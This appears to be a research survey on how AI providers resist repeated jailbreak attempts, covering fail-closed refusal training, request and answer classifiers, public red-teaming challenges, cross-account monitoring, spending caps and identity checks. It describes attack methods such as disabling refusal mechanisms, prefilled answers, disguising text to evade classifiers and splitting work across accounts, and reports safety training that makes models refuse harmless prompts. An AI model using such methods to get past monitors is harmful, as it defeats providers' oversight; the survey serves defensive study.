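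The fixed answer may also be harmful, and then everyone who sends that prompt gets it. In the earlier test of five small models, some greedy answers were harmful, and fixing the randomness would have made them permanent.

A similar problem appears in research on unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget particular information, such as private data. According to *Leak@k* (2025), most tests of unlearning use greedy decoding and so miss information that leaks over repeated samples. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) cites earlier work in which ordinary sampling recovered information that most of the models had supposedly forgotten.

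One proposed remedy was to train the model to vary its answers less. *Leak@k* argues instead that proper unlearning should preserve this variety while ensuring that the model never samples the sensitive tokens. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) helps explain why the information can resurface. Its researchers trained small decoders to read models' internal values after unlearning and found that current methods mostly suppress the information at the output without erasing it from earlier layers.

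### Training refusals that don't depend on one mechanism

Safety training can also fail under repetition because the model's refusals depend on too few internal mechanisms. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that disabling a single pattern of internal activity stopped several open-weight models from refusing most harmful requests. They call such models "fail-open" and wanted models that fail closed, meaning they still refuse when one mechanism stops working.

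The training runs in ten rounds. In each round, software finds a pattern that the model uses to refuse, disables it along with those found in earlier rounds, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests. With these patterns disabled, the model has to learn a new way to refuse. The training also keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model.

This method gave Llama 3 8B working backups. Disabling all ten patterns at once raised the share of harmful answers from 0% to only 1%. In a comparison version, where each round disabled only the latest pattern, the share rose to 97%.

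Coalson and Hong then ran Hughes and colleagues' attack on two models. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer with Coalson and Hong's method and with each of four earlier methods.

| Extra training | Llama 2 7B, 1,200 attempts | Llama 2 7B, 7,200 attempts | Gemma 2 2B, 1,200 attempts | Gemma 2 2B, 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 98% | 73.9% | 82% |
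| Fail-closed | 8.4% | 14% | 7.5% | 12% |
| DeepRefusal: disables one refusal pattern at random points | 11.7% | 24% | 1.3% | 8% |
| LAT: disturbs the model's internal activity | 9.6% | 20% | 6.0% | 10% |
| CAT: disturbs the numerical form of the prompt | 17.3% | 22% | 32.9% | 48% |
| RT: practises refusing after a harmful start | 40.7% | 58% | 7.8% | 12% |

Fail-closed training had the lowest attack success rate on Llama 2 7B, but DeepRefusal and LAT did better on Gemma 2 2B. The differences on Gemma may not mean much. Every rate at 7,200 attempts is a multiple of 2%, which suggests that the test used 50 requests. If so, the gap between 12% and 8% is only two requests.

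The results don't settle whether the training made any requests impossible to succeed with. On Llama 2 7B, the success rate with fail-closed training rose by only half a percentage point between 4,800 and 7,200 attempts, which is consistent with the remaining requests never succeeding. But 7,200 failures in a row rule out only values of *p* above about 0.04%.

Stronger refusals also make models somewhat less useful. Coalson and Hong gave each model 50 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Gemma 2 2B originally answered 98% of them. It answered 88% after fail-closed training, 76% after LAT and 34% after DeepRefusal, so DeepRefusal's lower attack success rate came with many more refusals of harmless prompts. Llama 2 7B originally answered only 72% of the prompts, and it answered 46% after fail-closed training.

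Across six other attacks and five models, fail-closed training had the lowest average attack success rate, at 1.6%. The rate for LAT was 2.1%, a difference just short of statistical significance. But even with fail-closed training, Llama 3 8B gave a harmful answer more than 83% of the time when the test supplied the opening of a compliant answer. An API that rejects prefilled answers would block this attack on a hosted model.

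The test of repeated attempts used two models, one from 2023 with 7 billion parameters and one from 2024 with 2 billion. Coalson and Hong didn't test models that reason before they answer, which may produce refusals differently, so it's unclear how much the method would help a leading commercial model. Protection built into an open-weight model stays with it when someone downloads it, unlike an outside filter, but further fine-tuning could weaken that protection.

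### Checking the request first

A separate model can also read each request and block dangerous ones before the main model answers. In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) tested such a filter on altered requests like those of Hughes and colleagues. The filter reasons in writing about whether a request could be dangerous or an attempt to trick a model, then ends with "yes" or "no".

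Because the evaluator's answers also vary, the system asks it five times when the evaluator is Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 25 times when it is the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Each "yes" adds two points and each "no" subtracts one, and the system blocks the request if the total is positive. With five evaluations, two "yes" votes are enough to block it.

Sampling the evaluator repeatedly helps the defender. If the evaluator recognises a dangerous request 80% of the time and its votes are independent, the chance of getting fewer than two "yes" votes in five is 0.7%. Extra votes don't help with a request that the evaluator never recognises. In the tests, Claude voted "no" all five times on one altered request for offensive text.

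| Requests | Number | Blocked with Claude | Blocked with Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, had worked on leading models | 1,045 | 100% | 100% |
| Altered, had worked on Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Altered at random | 1,590 | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| Harmful, unaltered | 159 | 100% | 98.7% |
| Harmless | 250 | 0% | 0.4% |

When used as an evaluator, Llama 3 8B blocked nearly all the requests that it had answered harmfully as an assistant. It could identify harmful requests when asked about the danger directly, even where its safety training had not made it refuse them.

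Armstrong and colleagues expect the filter to make the attack about 500 times harder without changing the exponent of the power law, so they expect attackers to need more attempts but still be able to get harmful answers. In their replication of the attack, about one altered request in 30 got a harmful answer from Llama 3 8B. A 500-fold reduction would lower that to about one in 15,000, and a program could send that many requests in 15 minutes.

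That estimate assumes the filter works equally well on every request, but nearly all of its misses were requests for slanted political articles or offensive text. One request for offensive text got through in several altered forms. The filter may therefore barely slow down someone who wants that sort of text, while stopping almost every request for help with a weapon.

A bigger weakness of the test is that the altered requests came from attacks on models without the filter. A real attacker would look for wordings that get past both the filter and the model. Armstrong and colleagues argue that this is hard because the request must be clear enough for the main model to answer but too obscure for the evaluator to recognise. Their argument is strongest when the evaluator understands altered text at least as well as the main model.

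The test for false alarms was also small. Claude wrongly blocked none of 250 harmless requests, but the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate extends to about 1.5%. Running 25 evaluations before each answer would add computation, although Armstrong and colleagues found that 12 were nearly as effective.

They briefly tried checking the model's answers instead of the requests. With Llama 3 8B as the evaluator, this blocked only 760 of 1,000 answers to altered requests that had succeeded, perhaps because the evaluator's standard of harm was looser than the original judge's. But three of those requests had passed one of the request filters, and this check blocked the answers to all three, so checking both requests and answers could catch more than checking either alone.

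More recent work has not solved the problem of repeated attempts. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) offers a mathematical guarantee for a request filter but explicitly excludes attackers who send repeated queries. The paper tests that case separately, on variants of 30 malicious requests, and presents the result only as a diagnostic. A guarantee about average errors does not automatically carry over to repeated attempts, because even a small chance of a miss adds up over many tries.

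*DoubtProbe* (2026) describes weaknesses both in filters fitted to a particular set of examples and in filters that rely on a model's judgement of a prompt. It proposes checking a request's structure as well as its meaning, since some attacks visibly distort the text while others read like normal prose.

### Classifiers that also read the answer

A filter that checks only the request has to predict what the model will write. Checking the answer has an advantage against repeated attempts, because any useful answer has to contain the harmful information in some form. If the filter reliably recognises that information, sampling another answer with the same content doesn't help the attacker.

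Anthropic's best-known filters screen both requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained them from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. A model generates example requests and answers for each category, and software rewrites them in other languages and in the style of known attacks. One classifier then learns to screen requests. Another scores the answer token by token as the main model writes it, and can stop the answer partway through.

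Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most questions in a field. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. None of the reported jailbreaks got the model to answer all ten questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

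But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic in Anthropic's chat application, which made it impractical. Sharma and colleagues then trained a version that increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and required 23.7% more computation. In an automated test on chemical weapons, this version cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%.

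The researchers also measured what each classifier contributed on a sample of prompts from the prototype test. With safety training alone, the attack success rate was about 14%. Adding a request classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 interactions with the model over about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants succeeded in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

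The organisers made the task easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, but a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them after spotting a new method.

Unlike repeating one request, searching for a universal jailbreak can produce a method that works on other questions. The search may take hundreds of thousands of attempts, but whoever finds the method can then get further answers with far fewer, and can share it. Because the search only has to be done once, the share of its attempts that succeeded doesn't give a *p* that applies to the next question.

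### A cheaper and stronger successor

The first classifiers evaluated requests and answers separately, so they could miss a harmful answer that looked harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that evaluates the answer together with the request.

This took more compute, so they added a first stage that uses less to decide which exchanges needed closer checking. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates harm from the main model's internal values. The main model computes these values anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Only about one in 110 of those exchanges ends in a refusal, so the probe can flag many harmless exchanges without annoying many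 customers.

The table compares the stages of the project. A serious breach is an attack that got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of the test questions.

| System | Serious breaches | Attempts | Breaches per million attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (old system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
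| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system saves a lot of computing. Anthropic estimates that on Claude Opus 4 it uses roughly 1% as much computing as the model itself. Anthropic also reports an 87% fall in refusals, but that is relative to the 0.38% refusal rate in the 2025 paper. Relative to the old design as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it, the rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%.

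The final system's breach rate is based on a single breach, so it is weaker evidence of better protection than it appears. If the system were no better than the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaches on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but human testers' attempts are not. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests.

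Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, and they took 30 hours to find the one serious breach. Specialists outside the organised test found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort. Anthropic says that "no AI systems currently on the market have perfectly robust defenses".

Disguising text to get past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two methods of disguising text to a set of difficult science questions with known answers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one method and 32% with the other. An attacker without scientific training might not notice the errors. The difference between the two methods suggests that someone could find another that reduces accuracy less.

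### When several layers help

Two filters that each miss one in 100 harmful answers will together miss one in 10,000 if their mistakes are independent, but the second adds nothing if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Filters trained on the same examples are likely to share some mistakes, so adding more of them may do little against an attacker who has found a weakness in one.

Cunningham and colleagues compared how different filters ranked thousands of jailbreak attempts. The rankings from the probe and the external classifier differed more than those from two external classifiers. Combining the probe with the classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The probe uses the main model's internal values while the classifier uses the text, which may explain why they catch different attacks.

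Even imperfect safeguards can protect well against someone who needs many answers. Sharma and colleagues' most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a project needed ten such answers and the person had a 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6%. This assumes that the chances are independent and that partial answers are useless, and neither assumption is likely to be quite true. A universal jailbreak would undo most of the benefit, because the same method would work on nearly every question.

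These tests covered weapons, where a written list can separate permitted from forbidden information fairly well. Such a classifier would do little to stop automated fraud or harvesting, because each request can look ordinary.

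## What can providers do by watching and limiting accounts?

A classifier judges one exchange at a time, but a provider can also see which account sent each request, how often it sends them and how earlier ones were handled. If someone repeats a refused request, those records will show repeated refusals. One flagged request reveals little, because the sender could be a novelist or a toxicologist, or the classifier could be wrong. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of an honest customer's requests and its errors are independent. The chance of ten or more flags in 100 requests is then less than one in ten million, so chance is a very poor explanation for that many flags on one account.

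A classifier's errors are rarely independent. A toxicologist routinely asks about poisons, and a classifier that misreads one of those questions will probably misread others. A run of flags shows that an account is unusual, but someone still has to find out why.

### The chance of success before a ban

An attacker who keeps trying risks losing the account before the model gives a harmful answer. As a simple illustration, suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure leads to a ban with probability *q*. Attempts that end in neither change nothing, so only the relative chances of success and a ban matter:

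$$P(\text{success before a ban}) = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q}$$

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success (*p*) and each failure carries a 1% risk of a ban (*q*), the attacker has about a 9% chance of succeeding before being banned. Without bans, a patient attacker would be certain to succeed eventually. The risk of a ban per failure is ten times the chance of success per attempt, and the attacker gets only about 91 attempts on average before succeeding or being banned.

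Extra accounts undo much of this protection. The table shows the chance of at least one success for someone who uses several accounts in turn. The last column assumes that each ban gives the provider a 50% chance of finding and closing all the remaining accounts.

| Accounts | Provider can't link them | Each ban has a 50% chance of exposing the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 25% | 15% |
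| 10 | 61% | 17% |
| 30 | 94% | 17% |

Even unreliable account linking makes a large difference, because the attacker has to evade it after every ban. A provider that couldn't link accounts would have to raise *q* to about 10% to bring the ten-account attacker back down to 9%, which would also ban more honest customers.

The illustration keeps *p* and *q* fixed. An attacker who learns from refusals can raise *p*, while a monitor that becomes more sensitive after each failed attempt raises *q*.

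### Rate and spending limits

Limits on volume do little to stop repeated attempts unless harmful answers are very rare. An attempt that used 200 input tokens and 200 output tokens would cost about half a cent on Claude Opus 5.5, so Anthropic's lowest standard spending cap, $500 a month, would pay for about 104,000 attempts. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, 693 attempts would be enough for an even chance of getting one. If the chance per attempt were one in a million, reaching an even chance would cost about $3,300 and take nearly seven months under that cap.

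For spam or harvesting, which depend on volume, the monthly cap is a tighter limit than the rate per minute. A customer on Anthropic's lowest standard tier can receive up to 400,000 tokens of output a minute from Opus 5.5. At that speed, the output alone would use up the $500 monthly cap in about an hour. The API would then reject requests until the next month, unless Anthropic agreed to a higher limit.

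Google has similar caps for its Gemini models, according to Google's *Billing*.

| Provider | Lowest cap per month | Middle cap | Highest listed cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $500 | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| Google | $250 | $2,000 | $20,000 to over $100,000 |

Google and Anthropic both raise the cap as a customer builds up a history. Google's middle tier requires $100 in payments and three days since the first payment, and its top tier requires $1,000 and 30 days. Anthropic says its lower starting limits for new customers help prevent fraud and abuse. A banned abuser who opens a new account therefore has to start again at the lowest cap.

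Anthropic also limits how fast usage can grow. Under its "ramp limit", a customer's token use on a model can exceed its recent peak by only a set amount each minute. If a thief starts heavily using the key of a customer whose recent usage is low, this slows the increase, but only until the limit reaches the customer's normal maximum.

Spending caps also limit customers' losses when API keys are stolen. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced that Google's customers could set a monthly cap for each project. Google warns that a project may overshoot its cap because billing data can lag by about ten minutes, but the overshoot is small compared with the losses a cap can prevent. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reported a theft that ran up that bill in 48 hours, an average of roughly $290 every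 ten minutes.

A cap can hurt honest customers too. When a Google billing account reaches its limit, every Gemini project on it stops until the next month, including any that the customer's own users depend on.

### Monitoring across requests and accounts

Some providers already act on accumulated activity. OpenAI, for example, may temporarily withdraw access to some models when suspicious cybersecurity activity in a customer's traffic passes set thresholds. This is harder when an API customer is a company with thousands of users of its own, because all their requests arrive through the same account.

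OpenAI therefore asks these companies to attach a "safety identifier" to each request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends hashing a username or email address, which produces a code that stays the same for each person but doesn't show who they are. The identifiers are optional, but they let OpenAI cut off only the person responsible for misuse. Without them, the whole organisation may lose access.

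OpenAI also blocks identifiers linked to risky biological or chemical activity. It relies on the customer to stop a blocked person from opening another account, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*. Companies that may have little experience of linking accounts therefore have to do part of that work.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a provider could link accounts itself by comparing their conversations as they happen. A standard monitor first scores each conversation for signs of misuse. Software then groups conversations with similar content, even if they come from different accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious material, or a new request looks suspicious on its own, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request. This last step was rarely needed,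 so about 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay.

They tested the system on cyberattack exercises split across several accounts and hidden among ordinary conversations with coding and web-browsing agents. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests.

| Ordinary conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Ordinary conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
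| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Comparing accounts helped in both settings, but false alarms are a serious problem. At a false alarm rate of 1.47%, a service with a million ordinary conversations a day would wrongly refuse 14,700 of them. In the larger test, catching 85% of attacks meant refusing 4.3% of ordinary conversations, compared with 9% for the monitor that judged each conversation alone. These rates might be acceptable for choosing which cases to review further, but not for automatic bans. A real service has far more than 100 ordinary conversations for each harmful one, and Brown and colleagues found that the advantage of comparing accounts shrank as ordinary traffic grew.

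Brown and colleagues designed the monitor to detect work divided between accounts, but it also helped to catch ordinary jailbreaks. Six testers attacked successive versions of the system over two months, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user identities. The monitor helped because the testers reused variants of the same attack even after changing identities. It refused harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, while the refusal rate within a single conversation rose early and then levelled off.

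Monitoring across accounts can therefore detect a search for a successful variant, even if each account makes only a few attempts. The exercise was demanding in one respect, because the testers could see the monitor's scores and groupings, which an ordinary attacker can't. Brown and colleagues still conclude that monitoring across accounts helps with distributed misuse but doesn't solve it.

Following a single user across conversations is easier, but it has also had mixed results. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a monitor that does this but often missed harmful projects split into harmless-looking parts. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten policies for a provider with no reliable way to link identities. None of the policies both stopped such attacks and kept wrongful blocks within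 the study's limits. The researchers therefore call for better identity linking, a cost for creating new identities, or control over how people use the answers.

### Identity checks

An identity check makes each new account harder to get. OpenAI introduced verification for organisations in April 2025, saying that "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its rules. It required a government-issued ID, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI to Require ID Verification for Businesses to Access Future AI Models*. At that rate, someone with one valid ID would need more than two years to verify ten organisations.

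An analyst quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) noted that the process verified organisations, not their individual users. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now says that customers may need business verification, identity verification or both to use certain models, features or programmes.

Anthropic is introducing identity checks for some uses of Claude, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. An individual needs a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone acting for an organisation also has to give its legal name, address and registration number. Another company, Persona, collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic can view them, for example to review an appeal, but says it doesn't keep copies or use them to train its models.

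Banned users can still open new accounts despite these checks. The operator of the platform for virologists described earlier came back within weeks under new identities. But the checks make banned accounts harder to replace, because each new account requires a new identity rather than just an email address. The provider can also link accounts that share a name.

### Vetted access for sensitive work

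Providers can also use identity checks to decide who gets access to abilities that are useful for both defence and attack. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes that developers first define which uses justify access, then check who the applicants are and whether they can be trusted. Conditions of access could include limits on fine-tuning and penalties for letting unauthorised people use the account.

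Vetting lets a provider treat the same request differently depending on who sends it. A security team testing its own company's systems may need help that the provider would refuse a stranger. If the provider moves most such teams into a separate programme, it can apply stricter rules to everyone else while refusing fewer legitimate requests.

Vetting an account also makes it more attractive to thieves. To guard against this, OpenAI requires GPT-6 Cyber customers to set up their project and a list of approved network addresses before sending any requests. A stolen key is much less useful if it works only from the owner's network, though the restriction doesn't stop an intruder who is already inside that network.

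### What the law requires

Google DeepMind's paper compares vetting with the "know your customer" rules for banks, which are meant to combat money laundering and terrorist financing. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity.

The main laws on advanced AI impose no equivalent duty on the companies that run models, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026). The paper compares the EU AI Act, a US executive order that is no longer in force, and the UK's developing, non-statutory approach. All three base their thresholds on the computing power used to train a model, and none of those thresholds creates an obligation for inference (running the finished model). The comparison doesn't cover every law, so companies may still have duties under other rules, such as those on reporting safety incidents. Anthropic says its identity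 checks help it meet "legal obligations" but doesn't specify which ones.

Proposals for new duties have mostly concerned cloud companies that rent out computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a system in which they would verify their customers, record what they use and refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone unverified. Such checks suit training, which involves a few large customers running long jobs. Ansari points out that an API receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them written by programs, so a rule designed for training can't simply be applied to APIs.

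### Protecting keys

A provider can make stolen keys less useful by restricting what each key can do and shutting down leaked keys quickly. Google says its Gemini API has rejected keys that aren't restricted to particular services since 19 June 2026. Before then, a key that a developer had shared publicly for another Google service might also have let others use Gemini at the developer's expense. Google planned to stop accepting all keys of its older type in September 2026.

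By default, the replacement keys work only with the Gemini API. Attackers can find a leaked key within minutes, and Google says it can quickly block any key its systems detect has leaked. The company Truffle Security had called for the change and says it deals with the underlying problem.

An expiry date, which Anthropic now offers for new API keys, limits how long a stolen key works even if nobody notices the theft. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks, but they would have had a week at most if it had expired after seven days. However, the owner has to replace an expiring key regularly, and any software that still uses the old one stops working.

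### Sharing intelligence

An abuser banned by one company can move to another, so providers exchange warnings. The US agencies' joint advisory on distillation recommends this practice. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners among the company's sources of leads, and Anthropic says it shares what it learns with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

Companies can also share what they learn about attackers' methods without sharing customers' details. Anthropic matched the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and published some of the results in Verizon's annual report on data breaches. Security teams elsewhere can then look for the same techniques in their own records. Anthropic included only accounts for which it had enough detail, so the techniques that are easiest to recognise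 may be overrepresented.

Sharing identities would do more to link accounts across companies, but it would also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly banned a customer and others copied the ban, that customer could lose access to several services.

### Costs for honest customers

Customers who send many requests are the most likely to be wrongly banned. Suppose a provider's system had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly banning an account after each harmless request. A person who sends 1,000 requests a year would face a 0.1% risk over that year, while a company that sends 100,000 requests in a single batch would face a risk of almost 10% from that batch. A fair system therefore has to consider the proportion of suspicious requests as well as their number.

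Anthropic has an appeal form for people who think it banned them by mistake. OpenAI customers whose legitimate requests are repeatedly blocked can contact support with the error message, the time and a short description of the task. But OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual safety identifier that it has blocked for biological or chemical activity, so a mistaken block of this kind is much more serious than a temporary suspension.

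Monitoring also reduces privacy, because a provider can compare requests only if it keeps some record of them. According to Ansari, in May 2026 OpenAI normally kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, though some customers could have their content excluded or arrange for OpenAI to retain no data. Google normally kept such logs for 90 days, and for 60 days for certain advanced models.

A hospital or law firm may use a service only if the provider promises to delete its data. The provider can then still check each request as it arrives, but it can't later compare the text with requests from other accounts. The kind of monitoring Brown and colleagues tested depends on stored conversations, so it would be hardest to apply to the customers with the strongest privacy protection.

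Identity checks require people to trust another company with sensitive information. Some developers have objected to giving a contractor their government ID and a face scan, especially when they wanted to register as a business. A provider can limit this problem by checking only customers who want its riskier features, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but then other accounts remain easier to open.

### Protecting independent researchers

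Safety researchers who measure *p* behave much like attackers. They send harmful requests, repeat them thousands of times and record what gets through. If each attempt carried the 1% risk of a ban from the earlier illustration, a researcher would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000 attempts without losing the account.

Contracts add to the problem. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that the terms of many prominent AI services forbid or discourage the work needed to find and disclose weaknesses. It also says that developers have targeted researchers over their work and told some to remove parts of their findings. Computer security had similar conflicts before companies set up ways for outsiders to report flaws.

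*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a "safe harbour" for this work, which would protect researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions. Legal protection alone would not be enough, since a researcher whose account is suspended can't finish the experiment. To claim the protection, researchers would have to show that they had disclosed weaknesses responsibly and had not misused sensitive information.

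Without waiting for legislation, developers could publish permission for specified kinds of testing, provide a channel for reports and promise not to retaliate. This would also help their monitoring, because they could exempt approved researchers' accounts from automatic bans and concentrate on the rest. But an attacker might pose as a researcher, so approval would need some of the same checks as vetted access. Those checks could exclude students or independent researchers who lack institutional backing.

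### Stolen accounts and open-weight models

An identity check confirms who opened an account, but a thief may be using it. The owner may already have passed the check, built up a payment history and earned higher limits. The best sign of theft may be a change in how the account is used. The company in the Gemini case normally spent $180 a month, and the thief spent about 38 years' worth in two days. The same spending would be much harder to notice at a company that always spends that much.

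Ansari rated 20 ways of overseeing models in use against 12 combinations of an adversary's role and resources. Ansari judged account identification and request tracing adequate against two of the six combinations relevant to them, partly adequate against two and inadequate against two. Ansari judged rate limits adequate against two combinations and partly adequate against four. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, although a second reviewer agreed exactly on five of the seven measures they checked.

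No measure in Ansari's survey was adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model is in a similar position, because no provider sees the requests. This makes *q* zero in the earlier illustration, so the formula gives certain success for any *p* above zero. The only limits are time and the cost of computing.

A hosting service could still monitor the accounts of people who run open-weight models on it. Cloud companies' customer checks might also cover people who rent very large amounts of computing power. Neither measure affects a small model on a person's own computer, so account controls mainly protect against misuse that needs abilities found only in hosted models.
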